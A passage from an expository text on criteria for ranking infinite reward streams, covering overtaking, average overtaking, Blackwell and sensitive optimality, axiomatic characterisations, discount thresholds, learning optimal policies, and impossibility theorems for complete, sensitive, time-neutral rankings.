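One drawback is that overtaking depends on the exact order of the rewards, and moving them by no more than two places can reverse a ranking. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare 3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first stream leads at every T, alternately by 1.5 and 0.5. They then reorder the steps in the same way for both streams. Step 2 becomes step 1, every later even step moves two places earlier, and every odd step moves two places later. The streams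 become 0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and the second stream now leads at every T.

Average reward is less sensitive to order. Moving every reward by at most two places cannot change the average, but a more drastic reordering can. For example, spreading out the ones in 1, 0, 1, 0, … to get 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … lowers the average from 1/2 to 1/3.

Asheim and colleagues want a criterion that ranks two streams the same way whenever the same reordering is applied to both, and theirs leaves the pair above unranked. This requirement makes sense when the positions in a stream stand for people, who have no natural order. It is less compelling for an agent's rewards, which arrive in a definite order, and a judge who stops at step T misses whatever comes later.

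### Waiting forever

A criterion that ranks pairs of agents does not always identify a best one. The strong form of overtaking optimality requires a policy to be at least as good as every rival, and Gale found in 1967 that such a policy may not exist. The weak form, which Brock used in 1970, requires only that no rival overtake the policy.

In a task from Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. This task has no best policy of either kind. At every finite horizon T, the agent does best to wait until the last step, as shown earlier. As T grows, these best policies approach the policy of never collecting, which earns nothing.

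Average reward cannot rank these policies, because a single reward averages out to zero and every policy ties with never collecting. Overtaking ranks them sensibly, with collecting at step 11 above collecting at step 10, and collecting at any step after the first above never collecting. No policy is best, because a later step always has a slightly larger reward, just as there is no largest number below 1. It is a mistake to take the limit of the best policies for longer and longer horizons and expect it to be a good policy.

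The same thing can happen when average reward does distinguish between the policies. Suppose an agent that starts work at step k earns (k − 1)/k at every step from then on, and nothing before. Its long-run average is (k − 1)/k, so a later start is always better. If T = 99, the best choice is to start at step 10 and earn 0.9 for 90 steps, a total of 81. If T = 9,999, the best choice is to start at step 100. The best starting step again increases without limit as T grows, and an agent that keeps postponing its start to match never starts.

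### A lead that never settles

Overtaking can also fail when there are only two policies. This example is adapted from one that Denardo and Miller published in 1968. An agent chooses once, at step 1. The prompt option gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The delayed option gives c at step 1 and then the same stream, so its rewards are c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….

The prompt option's lead is 2 − c after every odd step and −c after every even step. If c is negative, the prompt option is always ahead, and if c is above 2, the delayed option is always ahead. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead changes sign at every step, so neither option overtakes the other. Both are optimal in the weak sense, since no rival overtakes either, but neither is optimal in the strong sense. Average reward is the same for both options for every c.

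Average overtaking, which Veinott proposed in 1966, applies the comparison to the running average of the lead. The table shows the case c = 0.5.

| T | Prompt total | Delayed total | Prompt option's lead | Average lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

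The average lead approaches 0.5, so the prompt option is better. For any c, the average lead approaches the midpoint of 2 − c and −c, which is 1 − c. The prompt option is better if c is below 1, the delayed option is better if c is above 1, and they are equally good if c = 1.

### Is averaging the lead justified?

Averaging is convenient because it ranks options that overtaking leaves unranked. One reason to use it is that a judge may not know when the counting will stop. If T is equally likely to be any number from 1 to some large M, the expected final lead is the average of the first M leads, or about 1 − c. But a judge may know that T is even, for example because the steps alternate between day and night shifts and the evaluation always covers whole days. The delayed option then finishes ahead by c, so averaging gives the wrong answer for every c between 0 and 1.

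A better argument uses Koopmans' stationarity axiom, by which putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change how they compare. Suppose some payment c makes the delayed option exactly as good as the prompt one:

1. The streams c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 2, 0, 2, 0, … are equally good.
2. By stationarity, they remain equally good with c in front of each, so c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is as good as c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….
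3. It follows that c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is as good as 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ….
4. These two streams differ only in their first two steps, where one earns 2c and the other earns 2.
5. If the judge compares such streams by their totals, 2c = 2, so c = 1.

In general, the fair payment for delaying a repeating stream by one step is its average reward. The argument for this does not use averaging, which suggests that averaging is more than a convenience, and a theorem about Blackwell optimality generalises it. But the argument assumes that some payment makes the two options equally good. Leaving them unranked for every payment c between 0 and 2, as overtaking does, violates none of the argument's other conditions.

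Another way to deal with an alternating lead is to compare the totals only at regular intervals. Nakamura describes a fixed-step version of catching up, due to Lauwers and to Fleurbaey and Michel, in which one stream is at least as good as another if, for some k, its total is at least level at every k-th step. With k = 2, the delayed option is ahead by c at every check, so it wins for every positive c. Average overtaking ranks the two options the other way when c is between 0 and 1.

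However, a judge cannot combine fixed-step neutrality with both stationarity and sensitivity, as Asheim and colleagues show with an example like this one. Fixed-step comparison treats 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, … as equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good with a 0 added in front of each, so 0, 2, 0, 2, … is as good as 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. It follows that 2, 0, 2, 0, … is also as good as 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. But these two differ only at the first step, where the former has 2 and the latter has 0, so sensitivity requires the former to be better.

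Average overtaking also has weaknesses. Suppose one agent's total reward is ahead of another's by 1 at every square-numbered step and tied at all others. The first agent is never behind, so the catching-up criterion ranks it higher. But its average lead tends to zero, so average overtaking ranks the two equally.

The average lead can also fail to converge. If one agent is ahead by 1 for one step, behind by 1 for two, ahead by 1 for four, and so on, the average lead swings between about −1/3 and 1/3 forever. Averaging a second time does not help, because repeated averages of a bounded sequence converge only if the first average does.

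Two agents in a finite MDP cannot produce such leads if each always takes the same action in the same state. When their average rewards are equal, the lead approaches a repeating cycle, so its average exists.

### Axioms for the average

Recent axiomatic work makes clear what a judge must accept in order to rank streams by their averages. Nakamura considers complete rankings of the bounded streams that have an average, and proves that ranking by average reward is the only one that satisfies these five conditions:

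| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Uniform Pareto | A stream is better if it is higher at every step by at least some fixed amount |
| Finite anonymity | Reordering finitely many rewards makes no difference (time neutrality) |
| Continuity | If streams that are all at least as good as v come uniformly close to u, then u is at least as good as v, and likewise for "at most as good" |
| One-generation additivity | Adding the same amount to both streams at one step keeps their order |
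| Mean consistency | If u is at least as good as v whenever the average of the first T rewards replaces all later ones in each stream, for every large T, then u is at least as good as v |

Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity first imply that moving reward from one step to another makes no difference. Now suppose u has a higher average than v. Subtracting a small enough amount from every reward in u gives a stream w that still has a higher average than v, so from some step on, w's running average is higher than v's.

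For any such T, we can replace every reward after step T in w and in v with the average of that stream's first T rewards. We can then redistribute reward among the first T steps of v until v falls short of w by the same amount at every step. By uniform Pareto, the altered w is better than the altered v. Mean consistency extends this to the original streams, so w is at least as good as v, and u is better than w. Continuity covers streams with equal averages.

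Mean consistency, the least familiar of these axioms, in effect assumes that each agent will go on earning what it has earned on average so far. Earlier work used an axiom that replaces the later rewards in both streams with a common stream. Nakamura rejects that axiom for rankings that ignore finitely many steps, because such rankings always tie two streams with the same later rewards, and the axiom would then make all streams equally good. Mean consistency does not by itself imply ranking by average reward, since ranking streams by their lowest or highest reward also satisfies it.

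The more important choice is to require only uniform Pareto instead of sensitivity. Anyone who accepts continuity and ranks higher averages above lower ones has to make this choice. For example, one agent might earn 1 at every step plus a single bonus of 100, while a second earns 1 + ε at every step. The second has the higher average, so it must rank higher, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, its stream approaches a plain 1 at every step, so by continuity the plain stream must be at least as good as the one with the bonus. But sensitivity requires the stream with the bonus to be strictly better.

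Nakamura keeps continuity and completeness because they are appealing in themselves and may be essential in economic applications. To keep them, a social planner comparing policies over many generations might reasonably ignore a one-off gain. Ignoring the gain is harder to accept when we rank two agents whose only difference is that one earned more.

Pivato in 2022 and Li and Wakker in 2024 reached the average criterion by another route. According to Nakamura, both relied on separability, which means that steps where two streams agree don't affect how they compare. Their approach applies to outcomes of any kind, whereas Nakamura's needs outcomes that can be added. Li and Wakker also use periodic fairness, a condition on reordering rewards within the cycle of a repeating stream. Nakamura's counterpart makes 2, 0, 2, 0, … as good as 0, 2, 0, 2, …. In the example with the prompt and delayed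 options, this means a tie at c = 0, whereas average overtaking gives a tie only at c = 1. Periodic fairness therefore suits a judge willing to ignore a one-off gain, but not one who wants both sensitivity and stationarity.

These results apply mainly to streams that have an average. For bounded streams in general, Nakamura finds that the five axioms allow many rankings instead of one. All of them agree with average reward where it exists and never contradict the catching-up criterion. Some are complete and explicit, which is possible only because they give up sensitivity. The streaky agent's value must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, since it eventually leads any agent that earns less than 1/3 per step and trails any that earns more than 2/3. Ranking by the lower limit and ranking by the upper limit both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms do not determine whether the streaky agent is better than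 one that earns 0.5 at every step. They do rule out the Polya Index, which values the streaky agent at 0.

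## Blackwell optimality: best for every sufficiently patient judge

A judge who discounts future rewards can avoid choosing a discount factor γ by asking which agent has the higher discounted total at every γ close enough to 1. The late starter B beats the steady agent A by this test, because B's total is higher whenever γⁿ is above 1/2. In 1962, David Blackwell used this idea to define the best policy. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for every γ above some threshold below 1, no other policy has a higher discounted total from any starting state.

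Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process (MDP) has such a policy. An MDP is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and a finite MDP has finitely many states and actions.

### Why the verdict settles

Grand-Clément and Petrik's *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* sets out the standard proof in full. The proof begins with stationary policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Under such a policy, the discounted total from a state equals the current reward plus γ times the expected discounted total from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations expresses each total as a ratio of two polynomials in γ.

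The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either at every γ or at only finitely many. The ranking of two stationary policies can therefore change only finitely often as γ rises towards 1. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary policies, so there is a last γ at which any ranking changes. At any γ above it, some stationary policy is best from every state, and that policy stays best at every higher γ.

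The same reasoning ranks any two stationary policies from a given starting state, even if neither is the best. It also covers agents that count or learn, as long as their memory is finite, because the agent's memory and the environment's state form one larger finite system to which the same equations apply. B, for example, needs n + 1 memory states to keep track of its delay. So in a finite environment, a sufficiently patient judge can rank any two agents with finite memory unless they tie at every γ. The streaky agent of the previous section, whose runs keep doubling in length, needs unlimited memory, so the result doesn't cover it.

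### Average reward, bias and the terms after them

When γ is near 1, the discounted total of a stationary policy has a simple form:

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + b + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the average reward and b is the bias, the total amount by which the agent's rewards exceed or fall short of that average. The bias is the limit of the sum of r_t − g over the first T steps as T grows. If the sum keeps oscillating, the bias is the limit of its running average. A has g = 1 and b = 0. B has g = 2 and b = −2n, because it earns 0 instead of its long-run reward of 2 at each of its first n steps.

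As γ approaches 1, g/(1 − γ) grows without limit, so a difference in average reward eventually outweighs any difference in bias. At γ = 0.999, an extra 0.1 in average reward adds 100 to this term. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible average reward.

Bias matters when policies have the same average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a two-state environment that one can picture as a machine earning nothing. Its owner can leave it alone forever or pay 1 for an upgrade, after which it earns ε at every step. If ε = 0, both policies average 0, so average reward cannot distinguish them. But the upgrade has a bias of −1, and leaving the machine alone is better at every γ.

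In 1969 Arthur Veinott extended the comparison into a hierarchy. The judge compares average rewards first, then biases if the averages tie, then the next term of the expansion if the biases also tie, and so on. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) numbers these levels d = −1, 0, 1, and so on. A policy is optimal at level d if, for every rival policy and every starting state, its lead in discounted reward divided by (1 − γ)^d has a lower limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1.

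| First stream | Second stream | First stream's discounted lead | Level that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, … | (2γ² − 1)/(1 − γ) | Average reward (d = −1) |
| 0, 0, 0, … | −1, 0, 0, … | 1 | Bias (d = 0) |
| 1, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, … | 1 − γ | d = 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 0, … | (1 − γ)² | d = 2 |

The first stream in each row is better for every γ close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell-optimal exactly when it is optimal at every level. In an MDP with N states, it is enough to check levels up to d = N − 2. If the environment is deterministic and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, Allamigeon and colleagues show that a level proportional to √(N(1 + log W)) is enough.

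The third row also shows that Blackwell optimality violates time neutrality, the axiom that swapping two rewards makes no difference, because it ranks a reward of 1 at the first step above the same reward at the second. Average reward satisfies time neutrality but, as noted earlier, fails sensitivity. Comparing average rewards and breaking ties by bias, with no further tie-breakers, satisfies both axioms for the streams that stationary policies produce.

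### Five axioms that lead to the same policies

Blackwell's definition still depends on discounting. Jonsson derived nearly the same policies from axioms that involve neither a discount factor nor a horizon. He considers rankings of bounded streams of expected rewards, and these rankings may leave some pairs of streams uncompared.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Raising the reward at one or more steps and lowering none makes a stream better |
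| Time neutrality | Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference |
| Agreement with finite horizons | If one stream is better than another whenever zeros replace all rewards after step T in both, for every large T, then it is at least as good overall |
| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of two streams keeps their order |
| Additivity | Adding the same stream to both keeps their order |

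Suppose a ranking satisfies all five conditions, and under it some stationary policy in a finite MDP is at least as good as every other stationary policy from every starting state. By Jonsson's theorem, this policy is also best by average overtaking, which compares policies by the running average of the lead. In finite MDPs, average overtaking selects the same policies as ranking by average reward and breaking ties by bias.

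Comparing the prompt option (2, 0, 2, 0, …) with the delayed option (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) shows how the axioms work together. For c between 0 and 2, the option with the larger running total changes at every step, so overtaking does not rank them. Suppose c = 0.9 and a judge considers the delayed option at least as good as the prompt one.

1. By stationarity, the judge can put 0.9 in front of both. So 0.9, 0.9, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is at least as good as 0.9, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and therefore at least as good as the prompt option.
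2. But the twice-delayed stream trails the prompt option by 1.1 after one step and by 0.2 after every later step. It would still trail at every T if its first reward were 0.1 higher.
3. Sensitivity, time neutrality and additivity together imply that streams ending in zeros rank by their totals. By the third axiom, the prompt option is then at least as good as the twice-delayed stream with the extra 0.1.
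4. By sensitivity, the prompt option is strictly better than the twice-delayed stream without the extra 0.1, which contradicts the first step.

The judge therefore cannot consider the delayed option at least as good when c = 0.9, and the same argument works for every c below 1. If c is above 1, two delays put the delayed stream ahead from the second step onward, so the judge cannot consider the prompt option at least as good. Unlike the earlier argument for a fair payment of 1, this one does not need to assume that some payment makes the two options equal.

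Jonsson turns each remaining tie in average reward into a question about delay. Let L be the stream L₁, L₂, L₃, … of the first agent's leads over the second in total reward after each step. Subtracting the delayed stream 0, L₁, L₂, … from L gives the differences between the agents' rewards at each step. By additivity, the first agent is therefore at least as good as the second exactly when L is at least as good as the delayed stream. If the average of L is negative, starting with 0 more than compensates for the delay, so L cannot be at least as good as the delayed stream. The first agent can therefore be at least as good as the second only if its average lead is zero or more.

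This is the strongest reason to think that "the better agent" can be meaningful without a horizon. If two judges with quite different rankings both accept the axioms and each finds a best stationary policy, both policies are best by average overtaking. Every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is best in this sense, so the result is not vacuous.

A ranking can satisfy all five axioms and still have no best policy, as overtaking does in the example when c is between 0 and 2. To make a ranking match average overtaking completely on the streams of stationary policies, Jonsson adds two conditions: the ranking must compare every pair of those streams, and it must not change abruptly when a single reward changes slightly. He says he adopted these conditions only because the proof needs them. His alternative is a compensation principle, which says that a stream's average reward is always fair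 compensation for delaying the stream by one step. Together with sensitivity and additivity, this principle is enough to guarantee the match, but it assumes much of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

The theorem also compares stationary policies only with one another. Jonsson could not determine whether it still holds in finite MDPs when the comparison includes policies that change over time.

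### Impatience and risk

The theorem fails if any one of sensitivity, time neutrality, stationarity or additivity is dropped. It is unknown whether it also needs the third axiom. Time neutrality is the axiom that excludes discounting. A judge with γ = 0.9 satisfies the other four axioms and prefers A to B when B has a delay of ten steps. The theorem therefore gives an impatient judge no reason to become patient, and anyone who considers impatience legitimate can reject its conclusion without contradiction.

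A time-neutral judge can still account for a real risk that the task will end. Suppose the environment has a 5% chance of shutting down after each step and gives no reward afterwards. Every agent then has an average reward of 0, and its bias is its expected total reward. As with any random stopping point, this equals a discounted total, here with γ = 0.95. A time-neutral judge therefore ranks all agents in this environment the same way as a judge who discounts at 0.95 because of the risk. The two disagree only if the second judge discounts for some other reason.

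Relying on expected rewards is a more serious restriction. Sensitivity, applied to expected rewards, requires the judge to prefer an even chance of 1 or 4 to a certain 2, because the gamble's expected reward is 2.5. A judge who dislikes risk at a single step could rescale rewards so that large ones count for less, but that does not help with risks that persist across steps.

Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and the result determines whether it earns 0 at every step or 2 at every step. Another agent tosses a fair coin at each step to determine whether it earns 0 or 2 for that step. Both have the expected stream 1, 1, 1, …, so they are equally good under the five axioms. Yet after 100 steps the first agent has a total of either 0 or 200, while the second has between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

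A common way to include such risks is to value an uncertain total S at (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where a negative θ penalises uncertainty. With θ = −1, the long-run value per step is 0 for the agent that tosses once and about 0.57 for the agent that tosses every time. Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* why Blackwell's result does not carry over directly to this measure.

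Under discounting, the agent's remaining rewards shrink over time, and as they shrink it behaves more like an agent that ignores risk. Its best action in a given state can therefore depend on the step number. The best policy is usually not stationary, and the proof can no longer rely on a finite list of candidate policies.

Pitera and Stettner present a weaker result for environments in which any state can follow any other in one step. An agent can take the rule that the best discounting agent uses at one particular step, such as the tenth, and follow it at every step. If γ is close enough to 1, this agent has the highest long-run value under the risk-sensitive measure. How close γ must be can depend on which step's rule the agent follows.

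The order of the two limits matters. With γ fixed, the agent eventually settles on a policy that is best for a judge indifferent to risk. That policy can differ from every policy that suits a patient judge who dislikes risk, so a judge who cares about risk cannot find the right policy by watching what a discounting agent does in the distant future.

### How patient is patient enough?

The threshold for γ depends on the environment. For A and B it is 2^(−1/n), the value at which γⁿ = 1/2. At this threshold, the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry half of the total weight, is exactly n. The judge prefers B if and only if the judge's effective horizon is longer than B's delay. So for any fixed γ, the judge ranks B below A if B's delay is long enough, even though B's average reward is twice as high.

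Limiting the number of states does not help, because in Grand-Clément and Petrik's two-state environment the upgrade is worthwhile when γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. In another example, from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay idle and earn nothing or keep playing a game that earns it 1 per play. Each play has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a run of bad draws, and in the rare case that the run continues long enough, the agent loses 1 at every step forever. An agent that keeps playing is certain to reach this loss eventually, so a sufficiently patient judge prefers idleness.

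| Environment | Threshold for γ |
|---|---|
| A and B, delay of 10 steps | 0.933 |
| A and B, delay of 1,000 steps | 0.9993 |
| Upgrade that earns 0.01 per step | 0.990 |
| Upgrade that earns 0.0001 per step | 0.9999 |
| Permanent loss after 3 bad draws in a row | 0.9990 |
| Permanent loss after 6 bad draws in a row | 0.999999 |

No single discount factor is high enough for all these environments, let alone for all finite MDPs. A judge who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 will correct some wrong verdicts, but 0.999 may still be too low for the next environment.

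Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish two meanings of the threshold. One is the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The other, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, is the point above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. They found that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had confused the two. In one of their examples, the first is 1/2 and the second is 3/4.

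The same two values arise in a choice between doing nothing and a policy that earns −9, 42, −64 and 32, then nothing. The active policy's discounted total is (2γ − 1)(3 − 4γ)², which is negative below γ = 1/2 and positive above it, except at γ = 3/4, where it is zero. A judge using γ = 3/4 could therefore choose to do nothing, even though doing nothing is worse at every higher γ and by total reward.

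Anyone who knows the environment exactly can calculate a γ that is high enough. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Andersson and Miltersen first derived such a γ in 2009, for two-player games that include MDPs as a special case. Grand-Clément and Petrik later used a related method for MDPs. Any γ at which two policies cross is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at γ = 1. If the rewards and probabilities are fractions, multiplying out the denominators gives the polynomial whole-number coefficients. A theorem in number theory then limits how close together two of its roots can be, so the last crossing cannot come too close to 1.

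Allamigeon and colleagues improved the limit considerably by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because whenever a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. For an MDP with N states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, the threshold for ρ is at least

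1 / (4W · M^(N−1) · C(N + 1, ⌊(N + 1)/2⌋)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. In the game with three bad draws, W = 1, M = 10 and N = 4, so the formula gives 1/40,000. Any γ above 0.999975 is then sure to be high enough, and the true threshold is about 0.9990. For the same game, the formula in Grand-Clément and Petrik's paper requires a γ that differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁴.

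At least part of the remaining gap is real, because the game with bad draws has a threshold for ρ of at most 1/M^(N−1). The required patience can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states. The growth is slower without randomness, though Allamigeon and colleagues leave open how much slower. In an environment without randomness, a judge who wants only the highest average reward needs much less patience, because 1/ρ need not grow faster than W·N³. The same bounds hold for two-player games in which the players take turns and see everything.

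The dependence on the environment is more of a problem for judges who apply a fixed γ than for the definition itself. Someone who knows the environment can compute average rewards and biases directly, without a discount factor. In the last game, playing has an average reward of −1 and idleness an average of 0, no matter how many bad draws the loss requires. But a judge who only observes the agents would see the player ahead for a very long time.

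### Learning which policy is best

An agent or judge that does not know the environment has to estimate it, and exact ties then cause problems. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2026) studies whether a learner can identify a policy that is optimal at a given level of the hierarchy. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no early mistake is permanent.

In the paper's introductory example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run, plus a one-time reward of 3 if it starts in the second of two states. Another policy earns 2 + θ per step in the long run, with no one-time reward. The second policy is better if θ is positive, however small, and the first is better otherwise. Because the learner observes noisy rewards, it can narrow θ to a small range around zero but can never establish that θ is exactly zero.

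Choosing whichever policy looks best so far doesn't work when θ = 0, because the estimate of θ keeps falling on both sides of zero. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm instead treats differences smaller than about t^(−1/4) after t steps as ties, then compares the tied policies by their bias. Estimation errors typically shrink faster, like t^(−1/2), so a true tie eventually stays within the shrinking tolerance and a real difference eventually exceeds it. The probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy tends to zero at every level of the hierarchy, including Blackwell optimality.

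It is harder to know when the recommendation has become reliable. Suppose the learner must eventually stop and name a policy that has, say, a 95% probability of being correct, whatever environment it faces. Boone and Tuynman prove that the learner can be guaranteed to stop if and only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. Roughly, a policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action in any state leads to a higher average reward, and no change that leaves the average the same leads to a higher sum of immediate reward and later bias.

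The condition is the same whether the goal is the highest average reward, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy, so settling for average reward doesn't make a certificate possible where it was impossible before. In the example with θ = 0, the learner will almost certainly recommend the right policy after enough time, but it can never stop and certify that policy. Exact ties may be uncommon in environments with arbitrary numbers, but they are easy to create by design, for instance by including two equally short routes to one goal. Near-ties allow the learner to stop, but with noisy rewards the time needed to detect a difference θ grows roughly like 1/θ².

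### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's proof depends on there being finitely many policies, and with infinitely many states a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. In Hutter's task, for example, the agent can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. The best step to collect it comes later as γ rises, so every policy eventually stops being best. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, a Blackwell-optimal policy may also not exist with finitely many states if there are infinitely many actions.

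Even with only two policies, there may be no Blackwell optimal one. One example is a single choice between the streaky agent's rewards and a constant reward of 0.5. The environment needs infinitely many states to keep track of the ever longer runs. As γ approaches 1, the streaky agent's discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, keeps swinging between about 0.497 and 0.503. The better choice therefore changes infinitely often, so neither policy is best for every γ close enough to 1.

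In 1974 James Flynn showed that Blackwell optimality can conflict with average reward when there are infinitely many states. For example, if the constant reward is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the streaky agent has the higher discounted total at every γ close enough to 1, so choosing it is Blackwell optimal. But the two agents trade the lead in undiscounted total reward forever, and the streaky agent's running average keeps falling back to about 1/3. A judge who uses the lower limit of the average therefore prefers the constant 0.4.

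## Why no explicit rule can rank every pair

Overtaking and Blackwell's criterion both leave some pairs of agents unranked, including the streaky agent and the agent that earns 0.5 at every step. Economists have asked whether a better rule could rank every pair of streams. No rule can meet all four of these demands: completeness, meaning that it ranks every pair; sensitivity to a higher reward at any single step; time neutrality, meaning that swapping two rewards makes no difference; and explicitness, meaning that someone can write the rule down.

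A rule can meet any three of these demands, but not all four.

| Rule | Demand it fails |
|---|---|
| Catching up (cumulative totals from some step on) | Completeness |
| Lower limit of the running average | Sensitivity |
| Discounted total with a fixed γ | Time neutrality |
| The rankings that Svensson proved to exist in 1980 | Explicitness |

### Diamond's theorem on small changes

The economist Peter Diamond published the first impossibility theorem of this kind in 1965, and according to Lauwers he credited it to Yaari. Diamond required the ranking to be continuous instead of explicit. Continuity means that if no stream in a sequence is better than x, and the streams approach y so that their largest difference from y at any step shrinks to zero, then y is no better than x.

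As an example of the conflict, let x be a reward stream that starts with 0 and continues in blocks, where block n is 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Let y be x with the initial 0 replaced by 1. By sensitivity, y is better than x.

The fourth block of x is 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1. Moving the 1 to the first step and filling the block with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 gives a rearranged stream that is exactly as good as x, by time neutrality. This stream differs from y only in the fourth block, by 1/4 at each step. The same rearrangement with block n leaves a difference of 1/n. Streams as good as x therefore come uniformly close to y, so by continuity y is no better than x, which is a contradiction.

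The argument does not assume completeness, so a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked cannot satisfy continuity either. But continuity is the easiest of Diamond's conditions to give up. Lauwers calls it a rather technical condition because it depends on how one measures the distance between streams. If all pairs of different streams are treated as the same distance apart, every ranking is continuous.

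### A complete ranking that exists

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings with both sensitivity and time neutrality exist. Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) sketches the proof. The proof starts with an incomplete ranking, in which one stream is better than another if finitely many swaps of its rewards make it higher at one or more steps and lower at none. For example, 0, 5, 1, 1, … is better than 4, 0, 1, 1, …. Svensson then used a 1930 theorem by Szpilrajn, which guarantees that some complete ranking preserves every comparison in the incomplete one.

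With finitely many streams, anyone could complete the ranking by picking a winner for an unranked pair, adding every ranking that follows by transitivity, and repeating until no unranked pair was left. With infinitely many streams, Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice. This axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that selects one member from each, even when no explicit rule for selecting them is available. If the sets contain only positive whole numbers, the axiom isn't needed, because the rule "take the smallest" selects a member from each set.

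Zame points out that almost all of formal economics needs only a weaker axiom, called dependent choice. It allows an endless sequence of choices in which each may depend on those before it.

### No numerical score

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no sensitive, time-neutral rule can score every stream with a real number. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) adapts the proof, which needs only the rewards 0 and 1.

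Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let the stream X(r) have a reward of 1 at step t if q_t is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let X⁺(r) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1. By sensitivity, X⁺(r) scores higher than X(r).

If s is larger than r, X(s) has a 1 wherever X(r) does, and also at infinitely many other steps, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. After at most one swap, X(s) is at least as high as X⁺(r) at every step and higher at some, so X(s) has a higher score than X⁺(r).

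Each r therefore has a gap between the scores of X(r) and X⁺(r), and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, but Cantor proved that there are fewer.

The same streams create a problem for overtaking, even without time neutrality. X⁺(r) ends up permanently ahead of X(r) in total reward, and X(s) ends up permanently ahead of X⁺(r). Crespo and colleagues show that, as a result, no real-valued score can always give the higher number to the agent that ends up permanently ahead, even if every step is either a success or a failure. Average reward is a real-valued score, but it gives both agents the same number in many of these pairs.

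A rule for ranking agents can be clear even when no single real number can express it. One such rule compares agents by average reward and breaks ties by bias. The theorem therefore left open whether someone could write down a complete ranking that does not rely on a score.

### No explicit definition

In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that no explicit rule could rank every pair of reward streams while being sensitive and time-neutral. Zame confirmed this with an argument that uses probability. Suppose we have a complete, sensitive and time-neutral ranking, and we generate two streams by tossing a fair coin for each reward, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose also that the first stream has a definite probability of ranking higher.

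1. Swapping finitely many rewards within either stream never changes the verdict. By a theorem of Hewitt and Savage, an event that such swaps cannot affect has a probability of either 0 or 1.
2. The two streams are equally likely to rank higher, so neither probability can be 1. Both are 0, and the streams tie with probability 1.
3. There is then some stream z that ties with almost every stream.
4. Reverse the first reward of every stream, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The results are just as random as before, so almost all of them tie with z too. Almost every stream must then tie with its own reversed version, which sensitivity forbids.

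So the set of outcomes has no probability, and mathematicians call such a set non-measurable. In 1970 Robert Solovay showed that, if a further axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent, the usual axioms with dependent choice in place of the full axiom of choice cannot prove that a non-measurable set of real numbers exists. These axioms therefore cannot prove that a complete, sensitive and time-neutral ranking exists.

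The full axiom of choice implies that a ranking of every pair exists, but Zame shows that no formula can be proved from the standard axioms, which include choice, to define one. Some formula might still define such a ranking.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion without using probability. Suppose two agents take turns, each earning 1 per step while the other earns nothing. The steps at which turns begin form a list. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, …, the two agents are the streaky agent and the agent that earns exactly when the streaky agent does not. A complete ranking must compare the two agents for every such list.

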